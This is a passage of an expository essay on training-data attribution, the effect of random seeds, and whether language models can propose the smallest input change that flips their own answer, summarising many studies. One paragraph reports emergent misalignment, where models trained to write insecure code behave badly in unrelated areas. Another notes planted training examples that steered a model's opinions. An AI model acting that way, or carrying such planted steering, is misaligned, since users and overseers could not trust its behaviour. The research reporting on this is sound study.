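The oldest shortcut comes from 1970s robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017. It reduces the example's weight in training very slightly, instead of deleting it, and calculates how the trained model would shift. Let *L* be the model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training examples, and ℓ<sub>*z*</sub> its loss on example *z*.

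1. Suppose that *L* has a single lowest point, and that training finds it. Call the weights there θ*. The slope of *L* at θ* is zero.
2. Subtract a small amount ε of the example's loss. The lowest point moves to θ(ε), where the slope of the new total is zero: ∇*L*(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ<sub>*z*</sub>(θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The result is *H* · dθ/dε = ∇ℓ<sub>*z*</sub>(θ*), where *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how *L* curves around θ*.
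4. Solve for dθ/dε. With *N* training examples, setting ε = 1/*N* removes the example completely, so

$$m(\theta(D \setminus z)) \approx m(\theta^*) + \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla m^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_z(\theta^*)$$

A simple example is a one-weight model that predicts the same blood pressure for everyone. Training it on ten patients by minimising half the squared error sets that prediction to their average, 130. One patient has a pressure of 170. The curvature is 1 and the slope of his loss is 130 − 170 = −40, so the formula estimates that training without him would lower the prediction by 40/10 = 4, to 126. The exact result is 125.6, the average of the other nine.

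The formula works well here because the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and has one lowest point. A deep network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before the weights settle at any of them. The θ* of the first step then doesn't exist, and *H* may have no inverse. From 2017 to 2022, researchers mostly looked for ways to approximate *H* in large networks with less computation, and then found that the estimates agreed only moderately with actual retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) recounts part of the reason, which Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022: practical influence calculations often approximate something other than the result of retraining without the example.

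### One bit in one weight

To test how much a tiny change to a training run can matter, Summers and Dinneen (2021, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*) trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then repeated the run with the same settings and random choices, but changed one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest amount the computer can represent. Such a change would turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

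After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. After two passes the gap was 2.33 points, and after three it was 10.42. By the end of training both were about 90 per cent accurate, but they had become different networks. Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, choosing a different weight each time, and counted how often pairs of the resulting networks disagreed about a test example. They did the same for runs in which all the usual sources of randomness varied:

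| Network and data | Disagreement after one-bit changes | Disagreement when all randomness varies |
|---|---|---|
| 6-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet photographs | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small language model, news text | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |

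Changing one bit had almost the same effect as restarting from entirely different random weights, except on the easy task of reading digits. But linear models, whose loss is convex, followed nearly the same path through training after a one-bit change and gave the same answer on every test example.

The instability appears even when nobody deliberately changes the training. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image network five times with identical starting weights and data order. On ordinary processors, the five networks agreed on every prediction. On graphics chips, which developers normally use, variation in the hardware made the weights diverge within 100 steps, and pairs of finished networks disagreed on 3.7 per cent of test images. When the starting weights and data order also varied, they disagreed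 on about 8 per cent.

These results create a problem for the definition of influence. Removing one training example also slightly changes the weights early in the run. If a one-bit change is enough to alter one prediction in ten, removing almost any example should do the same, so the counterfactual would be determinate but unstable. The clinician could retrain with the same seed and without the guidelines, see the answer change from "high" to "low", and learn very little about the guidelines, because removing an unrelated document might have changed it too.

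The order of training examples can also determine which ones appear to matter. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. A standard method estimated that one of these images had a high influence when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

### Asking about this specific model

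One response is to hold everything except the data fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this single-model attribution. They describe a training set by a list of weights, **w**, with one entry per example: 1 for an example that is in the set and 0 for one that is not. Let *f*(**w**) be the measured behaviour of a model trained on that set, and let *f̂*(**w**) be an attempt to predict it. The expected error over random training runs then splits into two parts:

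$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - f(\mathbf{w}))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})])^2\big]$$

A better method can reduce the first part of the prediction error, but no method that uses only the data can remove the second, which comes from variation between runs on the same data. Suppose that, without the guidelines, half of all runs would produce a model that gives "high" a probability of 0.4, and the other half one that gives it 0.6. The best single prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.1 for every run. If we fix the starting weights and the data order, the second part becomes zero, and there is one answer to predict.

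*MAGIC* uses the influence function in its original sense, as the rate at which the final behaviour changes when a training example's weight changes. It doesn't assume that training reaches a minimum of the loss. It works backwards through the actual run, step by step, and adds up the contribution each step made to the final output. The calculated rate is exact, but the method extrapolates linearly from the actual training set to predict the effect of removing data, so its predictions should become less accurate as more data is removed.

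The method also requires the training procedure to be smooth. Let Δ(ε) be the change in the model's output when one example's weight increases by ε. In a smooth procedure, Δ(2ε) is close to 2Δ(ε). In a procedure that isn't smooth, Δ can change erratically as ε grows, and no simple rule predicts the effect of removing an example. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth, though researchers can often build a smooth version by making small changes. Researchers can also train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't estimate the effects of the data used in those steps.

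Under these conditions, the predictions were very good. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups of examples, retrained, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on test examples. A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the outcomes in the right order, and one around 0 means they are no better than guesses. With 1 per cent of the data removed, *MAGIC* scored 0.96 for a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Google's language model Gemma 2B, during further training on instructions, it scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. Its accuracy fell as more data was removed, up to 20 per cent.

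This is good evidence that a question about one specific model can have an answer that isn't chaotic and that people can find. The result depends on a training recipe that avoids the instability Summers and Dinneen measured, and a developer who wants such answers has to choose that recipe before training. The removed groups were also random, whereas a question about a belief usually concerns every document on one subject. The effect of removing all of those could be much less linear than the effect of removing a random 1 per cent. Each behaviour also needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

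Fixing the seed also leaves open how to remove an example, much as reusing a random number generator left a detail open for sampled text. Networks train on small batches of examples, so removing one can either leave its batch one short or move every later example up a place. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used both procedures, leaving a gap when it removed single passages and moving the rest up when it removed large groups. Both keep "the same data order", but they are different training runs. *MAGIC* in effect leaves a gap, since it sets the example's weight to zero. Leaving a gap seems the more natural choice because it changes less, but fixing the seed doesn't require it.

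### Asking about the spread of models

The alternative is to stop asking about one run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard a training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing an example would change that distribution. Let *P<sub>D</sub>* be the distribution of the measured behaviour over training runs on *D*. Then

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(P_{D} \,\|\, P_{D \setminus z}\big)$$

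where Δ is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It could be the difference between their averages, the difference between their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the results of one set of runs to turn them into the other set. Here too, somebody has to pick the measure, and the choice can decide which example comes out as the most influential.

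In one demonstration, small networks learned a curve from a set of points. Removing the 30th point moved the average prediction at a chosen position the most. Removing the 31st moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs, and it was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. In a second demonstration, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used their method to find images of handwritten digits that strongly affected the variance but barely affected the mean, and confirmed this by retraining.

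Suppose every model trained with the guidelines gives "high" a probability of about 0.5, while without them half the models would give it 0.1 and half 0.9. The guidelines then have no effect on the average probability, yet they are the reason the models agree. If the clinician asks what the model would have said without the guidelines, "the same, on average" would be true but would badly mislead her about any single model.

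A distribution gives graded counterfactuals of the kind Hájek recommends, such as "without the guidelines, 60 per cent of training runs would have produced a model that answers 'high'". Such a claim is definite once we specify the training recipe and how it draws its random choices. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and after long enough training, the old influence function approximates how the distribution shifts, even if the loss is not bowl-shaped. This may explain why it worked at all for networks that violate its original assumption.

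Ranking examples by influence remains difficult because the ranking can depend on what a person plans to do. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by a full point but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain once should remove the first, but someone who will retrain 20 times and keep the best model should remove the second, because that gives an 88 per cent chance of gaining the full point at least once.

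Panda and colleagues propose to define an example's influence by how easily one could tell, from the resulting models, whether it was in the training set. They prove that when training consists of very many similar steps, a single number, μ, measures this. Distinguishing the two cases is then as hard as deciding which of two bell curves, μ standard deviations apart, a value came from. At μ = 1, the best possible guess from one result is right about 69 per cent of the time. This restores a ranking, but only when training is long and regular enough for the theorem to apply.

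### What retraining experiments have found

The choice between one model and a distribution matters less if the variation between runs is small compared with the effect of the data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on many random subsets of the data, with several seeds for each subset, and divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of subset. The typical ratio was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task.

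For the image network, then, the seed mattered more than which random subset it learned from. The ratio λ also limits how well any method can appear to do. If a method's true correlation with the average effect is ρ, and each subset gets *R* retrainings, the measured correlation is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

With a single retraining per subset, even a perfect prediction of the average effect would score only about 0.48 on the image task, but about 0.85 on GPT-2 and 0.92 on BERT. The language model results are more reassuring, possibly because training for these models usually starts from weights that are already well trained. All three models are small by current standards.

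Those figures concern large subsets. Li and colleagues tested the removal of single examples, using 1,024 Wikipedia passages and a small version of GPT-2. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 more that each lacked one passage, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting weights and batches. Li and colleagues averaged the effect of each removal over the seeds and compared it with two influence estimates on 487 test passages. The rank correlations were 0.40 for their own method and 0.36 for an older one. Choosing the removals at random was fair to both methods, but many of the true effects may have been tiny. Even with the measured effects averaged over 50 seeds, both methods ranked them only roughly correctly.

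Removing groups of passages gives clearer results. For each of ten test passages, Li and colleagues also ranked all 232,585 passages in the full collection by estimated influence and removed the 128 most helpful. This raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the test passage by about 0.87 on average. Removing the least helpful quarter of the collection lowered perplexity by 4.2, although the model then trained for fewer steps. Claims about the effect of a large, well-chosen part of the data therefore seem much safer than claims about one document.

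### When the learner affects its own data

So far, removing an example has left the rest of the training set unchanged. This isn't true in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and learns from the rewards. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models after the initial stage, and the model's own sampled replies become its training data. If one episode had been different, the model would have behaved differently afterwards and produced different data.

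Rege distinguishes two counterfactuals that are the same when the training set is fixed. In a replay, the altered learner trains on the same later data as the real one. In an intervention, the history up to the episode stays the same, and the altered learner then collects its own data. The effect of the intervention equals the average effect of the replay plus a term for the episode's effect on which data came later.

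The two effects can have opposite signs. Rege proves this for a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options and sees only the chosen option's reward. An early experience can look harmful if the later data stay fixed, yet have helped by steering the learner towards better data. Someone who asks whether the model would be better off without that experience can get "yes" from a replay and "no" from an intervention, even if both calculations are correct.

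We can work out the result of the replay from logs of the real run, but in general we can't work out the result of the intervention. Rege shows that two environments can give the same result for every possible replay and different results for the intervention. The logs are enough if the learner affects the future only through the probabilities of its actions, those probabilities are known, and the real run had some chance of producing whatever the altered learner would have produced. They aren't enough if, say, the developers picked each new batch of tasks after testing the current model, by a rule that nobody recorded. The two counterfactuals differ less when the learner changes only a little at each step, so a replay may then be a good enough substitute.

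### Would it have held this belief or value?

A question about a belief or value requires all of these choices, but its usual wording specifies hardly any of them. "If the model had read less of one party's propaganda" doesn't specify which documents are removed, whether others replace them or training ends sooner, or whether the seed stays the same. The choice of documents matters most when a belief is overdetermined, meaning that several sources would each have been enough to produce it. If a thousand documents make the same claim, removing any one may change nothing, though removing all of them might prevent the belief. Common methods estimate the influence of a group of training examples by adding up their individual scores, which, as Tailor and colleagues point out, ignores how the examples interact.

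Researchers can check how much the seed matters by repeating the same fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) with different seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models by five methods on 11 mixtures of data about party politics, and measured how much each agreed with the Democratic side. Across three seeds, the typical standard deviation of the agreement score was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and method. A different seed could therefore change which side a model favors if its opinion is near the middle of the scale, but probably not if its opinion is strong.

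Other traits vary more with the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and tested them for cognitive biases that psychologists study in people. Some biases were consistent across seeds, but others scored near zero with one seed and much higher with another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuning could give a small Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Sampling noise may account for part of that gap, since the variation was largest when the researchers sampled the replies at random.

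In both studies, the general pattern varied less across seeds than the individual results did. The harmfulness score rose substantially on every seed, and bias scores averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of the fully fine-tuned model. The same holds for a much narrower trait in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), which altered how often GPT-2 saw certain verbs in a particular sentence pattern. Over five seeds, the model's preference shifted by an average of 0.73 when the evidence was amplified and −0.43 when it was weakened, and each shift had the same direction on every seed. The preference barely moved with control data. So a claim such as "this data made the model more harmful" can be true on every seed even when "this data gave it a score of 0.82" is true on only some. If we treat every seed as admissible, supervaluation counts the first claim as true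 and the second as indeterminate.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a model would have a trait at all. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. The effect appeared late in training, and stopping earlier removed it while keeping an average of 93 per cent of the performance on the narrow task. A slightly shorter run would thus have produced a model with a different character. By contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried several learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning, looking for a run that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. How much the outcome depends on details of the run seems to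 vary by model and task.

Models trained from scratch have more room to diverge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models with different seeds over the course of training. The models first rapidly became more alike, then diverged sharply, and only the larger ones later converged again. Since today's leading models are far larger, their beliefs may depend less on the seed than these studies suggest. But frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", converged faster and more reliably than the rarer content words, which mostly determine what a belief is about.

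Attribution can still help find the source of an opinion when one source stands out. Panda and colleagues report that their method reliably picked out planted examples that steered the opinions of Llama 3.1 8B. A belief absorbed from across the whole internet has no such source. An honest answer about other training runs would then probably be how often the model would hold that belief, and it remains open whether the model itself could report this frequency.

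### Why advice from one model can fail on another

Variation between training runs also affects counterfactuals about the input. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes how one task can have many equally good models that differ in their individual predictions, and how changing only the random seed can produce them. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set.

The woman whom the bank refused scored 8 (income/10 + savings/5, in thousands of dollars) and needed $10,000 more in savings to reach the required 10. Suppose the bank retrains and the new rule requires 10.5. If half of the past customers who scored between 10 and 10.5 repaid their loans, the two rules make the same number of mistakes, and the data give no reason to prefer either. If she saves the extra $10,000, the new rule will still refuse her, because it requires $12,500 more than she had.

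The advice failed because a minimal change stops at the decision boundary, and equally accurate models usually differ in exactly where that boundary lies. Bhojanapalli and colleagues connect disagreement between runs to confidence, the gap in probability between a model's top two answers. Runs should disagree less when this gap is larger or varies less between runs, but for an input on the boundary the gap is zero.

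The differences can be large. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another that is just as accurate. A systematic review, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), reports that counterfactuals from one model in a Rashomon set often fail on the others.

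The original counterfactual is still true. If the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her last month, the answer depends on the deployed model's rule, under which 10 more in savings would have been enough. If she wants to know what to do before she applies again, the relevant model may not exist yet. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose reducing disagreement between models by correcting mislabelled or unusual examples, repairing local biases, and adjusting pairs of models where their predictions differ. The bank can then distil the results into one model. Otherwise, it can look for a change that works under every model in the set, such as 12.5 more in savings for the two rules above. How far this exceeds the minimum change depends on which models the bank counts as equally good, and therefore on how much accuracy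 it is willing to lose.

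## Can language models name the smallest change that would flip their own answer?

In 2025 Mayne and colleagues asked seven language models to answer a question and then propose an altered input on which they would have answered differently. The researchers gave each model its altered input in a fresh conversation to see whether the answer changed, and compared the proposal with the nearest input that did flip the answer.

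### Three complete tables of inputs

The heart-disease table described earlier was one of three. Another listed 1,600 houses, with every combination of 20 floor areas, one to five bedrooms, one to four bathrooms and one to four floors. The models had to say whether each house was worth more than $1.5 million. The third listed 1,920 people, one for each age from 17 to 96 at each of 24 levels of education, and the models had to say whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The answers didn't need to be right, because the test compares a model only with itself.

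Since the tables were complete, Mayne and colleagues could look up the answer the model had already given for each altered patient, house or person. At temperature 0, this should match a fresh run, apart from rounding. OpenAI's o3 has a fixed temperature of 1, so its table holds one random draw for each input, and sampling noise may account for a few of its failures. The other models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1.

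The researchers asked for the altered input in two ways. In one prompt, they told the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the other one. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision, one just across the model's own decision boundary, and explained Gower's distance, which they would use to measure the revision's size. Gower's distance is the average change across features, with each change taken as a share of that feature's range. It is 0 between identical inputs and 1 between inputs that differ by the full range on every feature. A change of sex counts as a full range, so it adds as much to the distance as changing a patient's age from 30 to 80.

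Validity is the share of inputs for which the proposal flips the answer. Excess distance is how far a valid proposal overshoots the nearest flip, *x**:

$$\text{excess} = d(x, x'_{\text{proposed}}) - d(x, x^{*})$$

Exact match is the share of inputs for which the model names a nearest flip. If several flips tie, any of them counts.

Suppose a 60-year-old man has a blood pressure of 140 and a cholesterol level of 240, and the nearest change that flips the answer is lowering his blood pressure to 130. The distance to that flip is 10/70 divided by four, or about 0.036. If the model proposes a blood pressure of 110, the proposal is valid, but its distance is 0.107, an excess of 0.071. If the model instead proposes lowering his cholesterol to 225, the distance is only 0.025. This proposal must fail, because no change smaller than the nearest flip can change the answer. Failed proposals have no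 excess distance, so the average excess covers only the valid ones.

### Too far or not far enough

When Mayne and colleagues asked models for a change that would flip their answer, without mentioning its size, the proposed changes nearly always did so but were much larger than necessary. All of o3's proposals were valid on all three tables, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. An overshoot of 0.50 on the heart data is as large as moving a patient across the full ranges of both age and blood pressure, on top of the change that was needed.

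Many of these proposals were extreme cases. When o3 had to change a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46 per cent of the time it chose the largest house in the table, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Someone could make that proposal knowing only that big houses cost more.

Asking for the smallest change produced the opposite error. On the income table, average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The proposals were now so cautious that most of them left the answer as it was. Across all models and tables, exact matches rose from 2.9 per cent to 14.9 per cent, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any table. The heart-disease results show the trade-off between validity and minimality:

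| Model | Valid, asked freely | Average overshoot | Valid, asked for smallest change | Average overshoot | Nearest flip named exactly, asked for smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.19 | 32% | 0.010 | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.011 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94% | 0.41 | 34% | 0.017 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 91% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.007 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.47 | 23% | 0.071 | 10% |
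| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.34 | 19% | 0.005 | 10% |
| o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.021 | 18% |

The overshoots in the fifth column are tiny, and between 43 and 68 per cent of each model's successful proposals were exactly the nearest flip, but this probably has more to do with the patients than with the models. A model that makes a small edit to every patient's record will succeed only with those who happen to be one step from the boundary, and for them a one-step edit is both valid and minimal.

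The trade-off persisted across several changes to the experiment. Llama 3.3 70B showed it under three other distance measures, with validity between 12 and 15 per cent whenever the prompt asked for the smallest change. Twenty rewordings of each request made little difference, and neither they nor raising the temperature to 1 led to proposals that were both valid and minimal.

### Did the models have a boundary to name?

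Mayne and colleagues tested whether an inconsistent boundary could explain the failures, using the 50 rewordings described earlier, across which Llama 3.3 70B's income predictions disagreed only in a narrow band. Of the model's failed proposals, 91.4 per cent failed under all 50 rewordings.

If we treat the 50 versions as the admissible ways of asking, supervaluation makes most of the failed claims false rather than indeterminate. In these cases, Llama proposed an altered person and implied that it would have answered differently about them, which was false under every version. When Llama was asked for the smallest change, its validity on this table was 15 per cent. If we also accept every proposal that worked under at least one of the 50 versions, the figure rises only to about 22.5 per cent.

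This is good evidence about the forward question, but it doesn't settle the reverse question. The nearest flip may well change with the wording, and nobody measured by how much. A model that named the nearest flip exactly under one wording could miss it under another, so the exact-match scores hold only for the wording the researchers used.

The check also covered only one model and the simplest table, which Mayne and colleagues chose because it has two features and they could draw its boundary on a flat chart. In tables with four features, a larger share of the inputs may lie close to the boundary, where the answers are less steady. The prompt also defined "smallest" using Gower's distance, so the meaning of the word was not in question.

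### Arithmetic and self-prediction

To test whether the models knew where the boundary was but couldn't compare distances, Mayne and colleagues showed each model a house and four alternatives, and asked which alternative was closest under Gower's distance. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Over 1,000 trials, the models that reason at length before answering scored between 98 and 100 per cent, and the others between 58 and 72. Weak arithmetic may have held back the second group, but it can't explain why o3, which made no mistakes on this test, found a valid small change for only 40 per cent of the houses, or why DeepSeek-R1 70B did so for only 21 per cent, though it chose the closest house 99.8 per cent of the time.

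The reasoning models seem to lack an estimate of their own answers. The researchers read 30 randomly chosen reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B on the house table. The model handled the distances well, but it treated the boundary as belonging to some outside system and did not explicitly consider what it would answer itself. In one trace, the model had valued a house of 8,000 square feet, with one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors, at more than $1.5 million. Asked for a revision that would change its answer, it reasoned sensibly about houses in general, noting that bigger homes cost more and that extra bathrooms raise the price. It then proposed 2,000 square feet, one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors, a distance of 0.41 from the original.

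Mayne and colleagues then told the model to ask. Their new prompt set out a plan:

1. Propose an altered house.
2. Imagine receiving it in a new conversation, and predict the answer.
3. Check whether the predicted answer is the other one.
4. If it is, look for something closer to the original house. If not, move further away.
5. Repeat this for at least five different houses.
6. Choose the closest house that passed the check.

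The plan would work well as a search procedure if the predictions in its second step were accurate. The model followed the steps, but its validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and its average overshoot grew from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, it found that the smallest change to a house of 10,000 square feet was to reduce the area by one step, to 9,500. It then predicted that the smaller house would fall below $1.5 million, giving little reason except that area matters a lot.

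If the model followed the plan faithfully, it had predicted a flip for every house it chose, and more than three-quarters of those predictions were wrong. The error rate across all its predictions may be lower, because the last step picks the closest house among those the model expects to flip its answer, where an overoptimistic prediction is most likely. Searching for a minimum exposes small errors in self-prediction that would hardly matter for a larger change. The researchers also noticed that the predictions in the traces were often wrong, but they did not measure how often.

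They suggest that models may lack this skill because nothing in training rewards it. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text about the world, and the usual later stages never check whether it can predict its own answers in a separate conversation. They leave open whether this is a fundamental limit. How a model could have such knowledge at all is a separate question, which researchers have studied with experiments on introspection.

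### Larger models and film reviews

Kalyvas and colleagues reached a more favourable result in September 2026. They tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether a statement followed from a passage. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change the classification, and then classified the edited text.

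Larger models were much better at flipping their own answers. On film reviews, averaged over three prompt styles, 4 per cent of the smallest Llama's edits flipped its answer, compared with 89 per cent of the largest Llama's. For Qwen, the share rose from 12 per cent for the smallest model to 87 per cent for the largest. In a regression that controlled for task, model family and prompt style, each doubling in size added 11.9 percentage points to validity, the share of edits that flip the answer (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7).

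That figure is an average slope, and the trend can't continue for long because validity can't exceed 100 per cent. Much of the gain came among the smaller models. With the basic prompt, Llama's validity rose from 44 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 80 per cent at 8 billion, but only to 82 per cent at 70 billion. Qwen improved more steadily, from 65 per cent at 7 billion to 94 per cent at 72 billion. The open models that Mayne and colleagues tested all had at least 27 billion parameters, which may be why they saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success.

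Both studies asked for minimal edits, but the largest models in Kalyvas and colleagues' study flipped their answers about nine times in ten, while o3 did so 32 to 50 per cent of the time. The tasks differ in how much a model has to know about itself. Changing "dull" to "delightful" in a film review makes the review positive to nearly every reader or program, because the edit goes well past the boundary, wherever exactly that is. But whether a model values a house of 6,500 square feet at more than $1.5 million depends on the particular model, and can't be worked out from common knowledge.

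The basic prompt asked for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts, rather than what the model itself would answer. A model can do well on this task by knowing how sentiment works.

The studies also define "minimal" differently. For Mayne and colleagues, a proposal is minimal if it is close to the nearest flip, which they could look up. Kalyvas and colleagues could not search all possible reviews, so they measured how much of the original text survived. This measure doesn't show how large the overshoots were. An edit can preserve 80 per cent of a review and still change far more than necessary if one word would have been enough.

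A milder trade-off between flipping the answer and staying close to the original text still appeared across prompt styles. When the model first listed the words that had led to its classification and then changed only those, its edits were the closest to the original in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. But in 12 of the 20, the answer flipped most often when the model made its edit in the same conversation as its original classification. Listing the words first also made the edits overlap more with the evidence that human annotators had marked, so an explanation can look more sensible to people while being less accurate about the model.

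Zahra Dehghanighobadi and colleagues (2025) varied the model family, size, temperature and dataset. They found that models sometimes struggled to produce counterfactuals for their own answers, and that a model's answer to the altered input often differed from the intended one. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and also found that a model's counterfactuals don't necessarily change its answer. So the near-perfect validity of o3 and GPT-4.1 in the freely worded test probably depends on large models, easy tasks and permission to make big changes.

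### Medical questions with a fixed target

Real questions rarely come with a complete table of alternatives. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. After a model answered, the researchers picked another of the listed options. The model then had to rewrite the case with the smallest realistic change that would make that option correct, and answer the rewritten case.

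Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25 per cent, were valid. The most common failure, with 385 cases, was an edit that left the answer unchanged. Another 175 edits changed too many details. In 104 cases the model restated the target without altering any clinical facts, and the other eight had formatting errors. Edits were often too small in the tables as well, but that failure is less dominant here because a fair number of edits were too large.

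In one successful case, a patient weighing 50 kilograms needs heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the correct dose is proportional to body weight. The model had answered 1,500 units and had to edit the case so that its answer would become 3,000. It doubled the weight to 100 kilograms and then answered 3,000. In a failed case, GPT-4o mini had to edit a description of a young man with signs of bowel disease so that its answer would change from one tissue finding to another. It changed the patient's sex to female. The automated judge rated this edit as perfectly plausible, but the answer stayed the same.

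The test partly measures medical knowledge rather than self-knowledge, because the prompt asked what would make another answer correct. It also doesn't separate the model's failures from features of the question, because the researchers always chose the first option that differed from the model's answer, and in some cases no small change will make that option correct. They ran the medical models at temperature 0.7, so some answers may have changed, or failed to change, by chance. To count as valid, a change also needed approval from an automated judge, usually GPT-4o mini, which was one of the six models tested. No clinician checked the results.

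The differences between the models still suggest that answering a question correctly requires much less than knowing which facts the answer depends on. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, succeeded in 63 per cent of its attempts. DeepSeek-R1 32B answered 82 per cent of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 10 per cent of its attempts.

### Checking proposals instead of trusting them

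Even if a model can't reliably locate its decision boundary, the counterfactuals it proposes can be tested. Randl and colleagues sampled several at high temperature, reran the model on each, and kept those that flipped its answer. They also give a formula for the number of tries needed. They found that this method solved the problem of invalid counterfactuals and was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard technique that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

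This can take little computation. If each proposal has a one-in-four chance of flipping the answer, and the proposals are independent, then 11 of them will include at least one success 96 per cent of the time. But the chance varies from case to case. The first small edit may work for a patient close to the boundary, while a hundred small edits may all fail for one far from it, in which case the model has to propose larger ones.

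Checking can show that a counterfactual is valid, but not that it is minimal. The distance to the closest proposal that passes the check is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest flip. The certified radius discussed earlier is a lower limit, so the two methods together could give a range for that distance.

Feedback can make the search more efficient. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) have a language model repeatedly revise a failed counterfactual using three kinds of feedback: the classifier's confidence, the estimated importance of parts of the text, and written comments. They report a better balance between validity and minimality than three existing methods.

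Training can also improve the proposals. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters write several counterfactuals for each text, in seven languages. They scored each counterfactual on whether it flipped the model's answer (validity), how decisively it did so, and how little it changed the text. They then trained each model to prefer its best attempt over its worst. Compared with step-by-step reasoning without this training, validity rose by an average of 12.55 per cent, and the edits did not become larger. For the smallest Gemma model, validity rose from 62 to 68 per cent on one dataset and from 53 to 60 per cent on the other.

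The trade-off is therefore not fixed, at least for small models and for closeness to the original text. The gain is modest, though, and may come partly from the model learning which kinds of edit usually work rather than learning more about its own decision boundary. *MACRO* did not measure the distance to the nearest change that would flip the answer.

A more direct remedy is to train a model on the forward question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the verified results of many prompt edits to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both models it reports on improved substantially, even on a kind of test that their training had not included. Mayne and colleagues thought this sort of learning objective was missing. Accurate answers to the forward question would help with the reverse one, because a model could rely on them when running the six-step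 plan, but the search would still magnify any remaining errors.

### No test yet on the strongest models of 2026

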